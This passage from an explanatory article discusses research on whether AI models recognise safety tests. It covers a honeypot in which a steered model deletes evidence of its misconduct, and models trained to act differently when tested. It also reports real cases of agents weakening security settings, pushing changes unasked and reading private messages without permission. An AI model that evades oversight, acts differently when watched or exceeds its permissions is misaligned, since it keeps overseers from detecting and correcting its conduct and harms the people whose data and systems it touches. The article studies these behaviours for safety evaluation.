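One honeypot gives some reason to think that steering can expose what a model would otherwise do. The model learns that a compliance scan is about to uncover its misconduct, and it can delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it towards treating the scene as a conversation with a user, it deleted the files. Anthropic reads this as a hint that the model had silently recognised the test and that this affected its original refusal.

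But the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in these scenes usually do discuss it. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning. Either would be a product of the intervention. Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly, but the question here is whether the model behaves as it would in a real situation.

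Anthropic also has a little evidence that doesn't depend on steering. The four features it had first identified became more active on test scenes during training. In 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, their activity was also slightly better than chance at predicting which answers would be misaligned, even among answers that didn't mention a test. These features therefore account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

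Steering has also worked where researchers already knew how the model behaved in deployment. Hua and his collaborators trained models to act differently in tests and in deployment, then steered them into showing their deployment behaviour on prompts that would normally trigger the test behaviour. But a model deliberately trained to have two modes may be easier to switch than one that merely becomes more cautious when it suspects a test.

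The importance weights that Angell and colleagues use can't estimate the rate the developer wants, which is the rate on a different prompt, one that the model doesn't suspect is a test. The weights convert a steered model's answers into a rate for the unsteered model on the same prompt, and Sonnet 4.5's rate on these prompts is already known to be near zero. It would be more useful to compare the strength of the recognition features under steering with their strength in real working sessions. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't garble the text, and that procedure doesn't ensure that the model stays within its normal range.

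Hua reports that in the tests for Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, steering reduced mentions of a test but had little effect on misbehaviour. He suspects that Opus 4.5, which was trained without honeypots, relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. He still wished Anthropic had steered at several layers and brought the mentions down to zero. A commenter objected that the model might then only stop talking about tests and still recognise them.

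Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal states largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the company has seen "only modest behavioral effects". If that continues, staged tests will remain informative even when models recognise them. But a model that knows it is in a test can still behave well for reasons that also apply outside one. Suppressing that knowledge is still the only one of these methods meant to test whether the good behaviour depends on it.

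### Misbehaviour that nobody staged

The dispute over whether staged scenarios are too contrived would matter less if agents did similar things during ordinary work. Before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, staff used it for programming while an older model checked about 10% of the new model's actions. Very rarely, Sonnet 4.5 wrote code with weaker security settings than intended or pushed changes to an internal system without being asked. It did not try to hide these actions.

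OpenAI had more serious problems in 2026. Its model for very long tasks misbehaved during internal use, and GPT-6 Astra read private messages without permission in a replayed programming task that contained no planned shutdown or secret affair.

Agents can therefore exceed their permissions without a scenario written to make them do it. These cases are weaker evidence about blackmail, which is much more drastic, and they don't show a concern for self-preservation. Astra was carrying out its assigned task by means it wasn't permitted to use, which fits Järviniemi and colleagues' finding that a stated goal affects behaviour more reliably than a threat to the model does.
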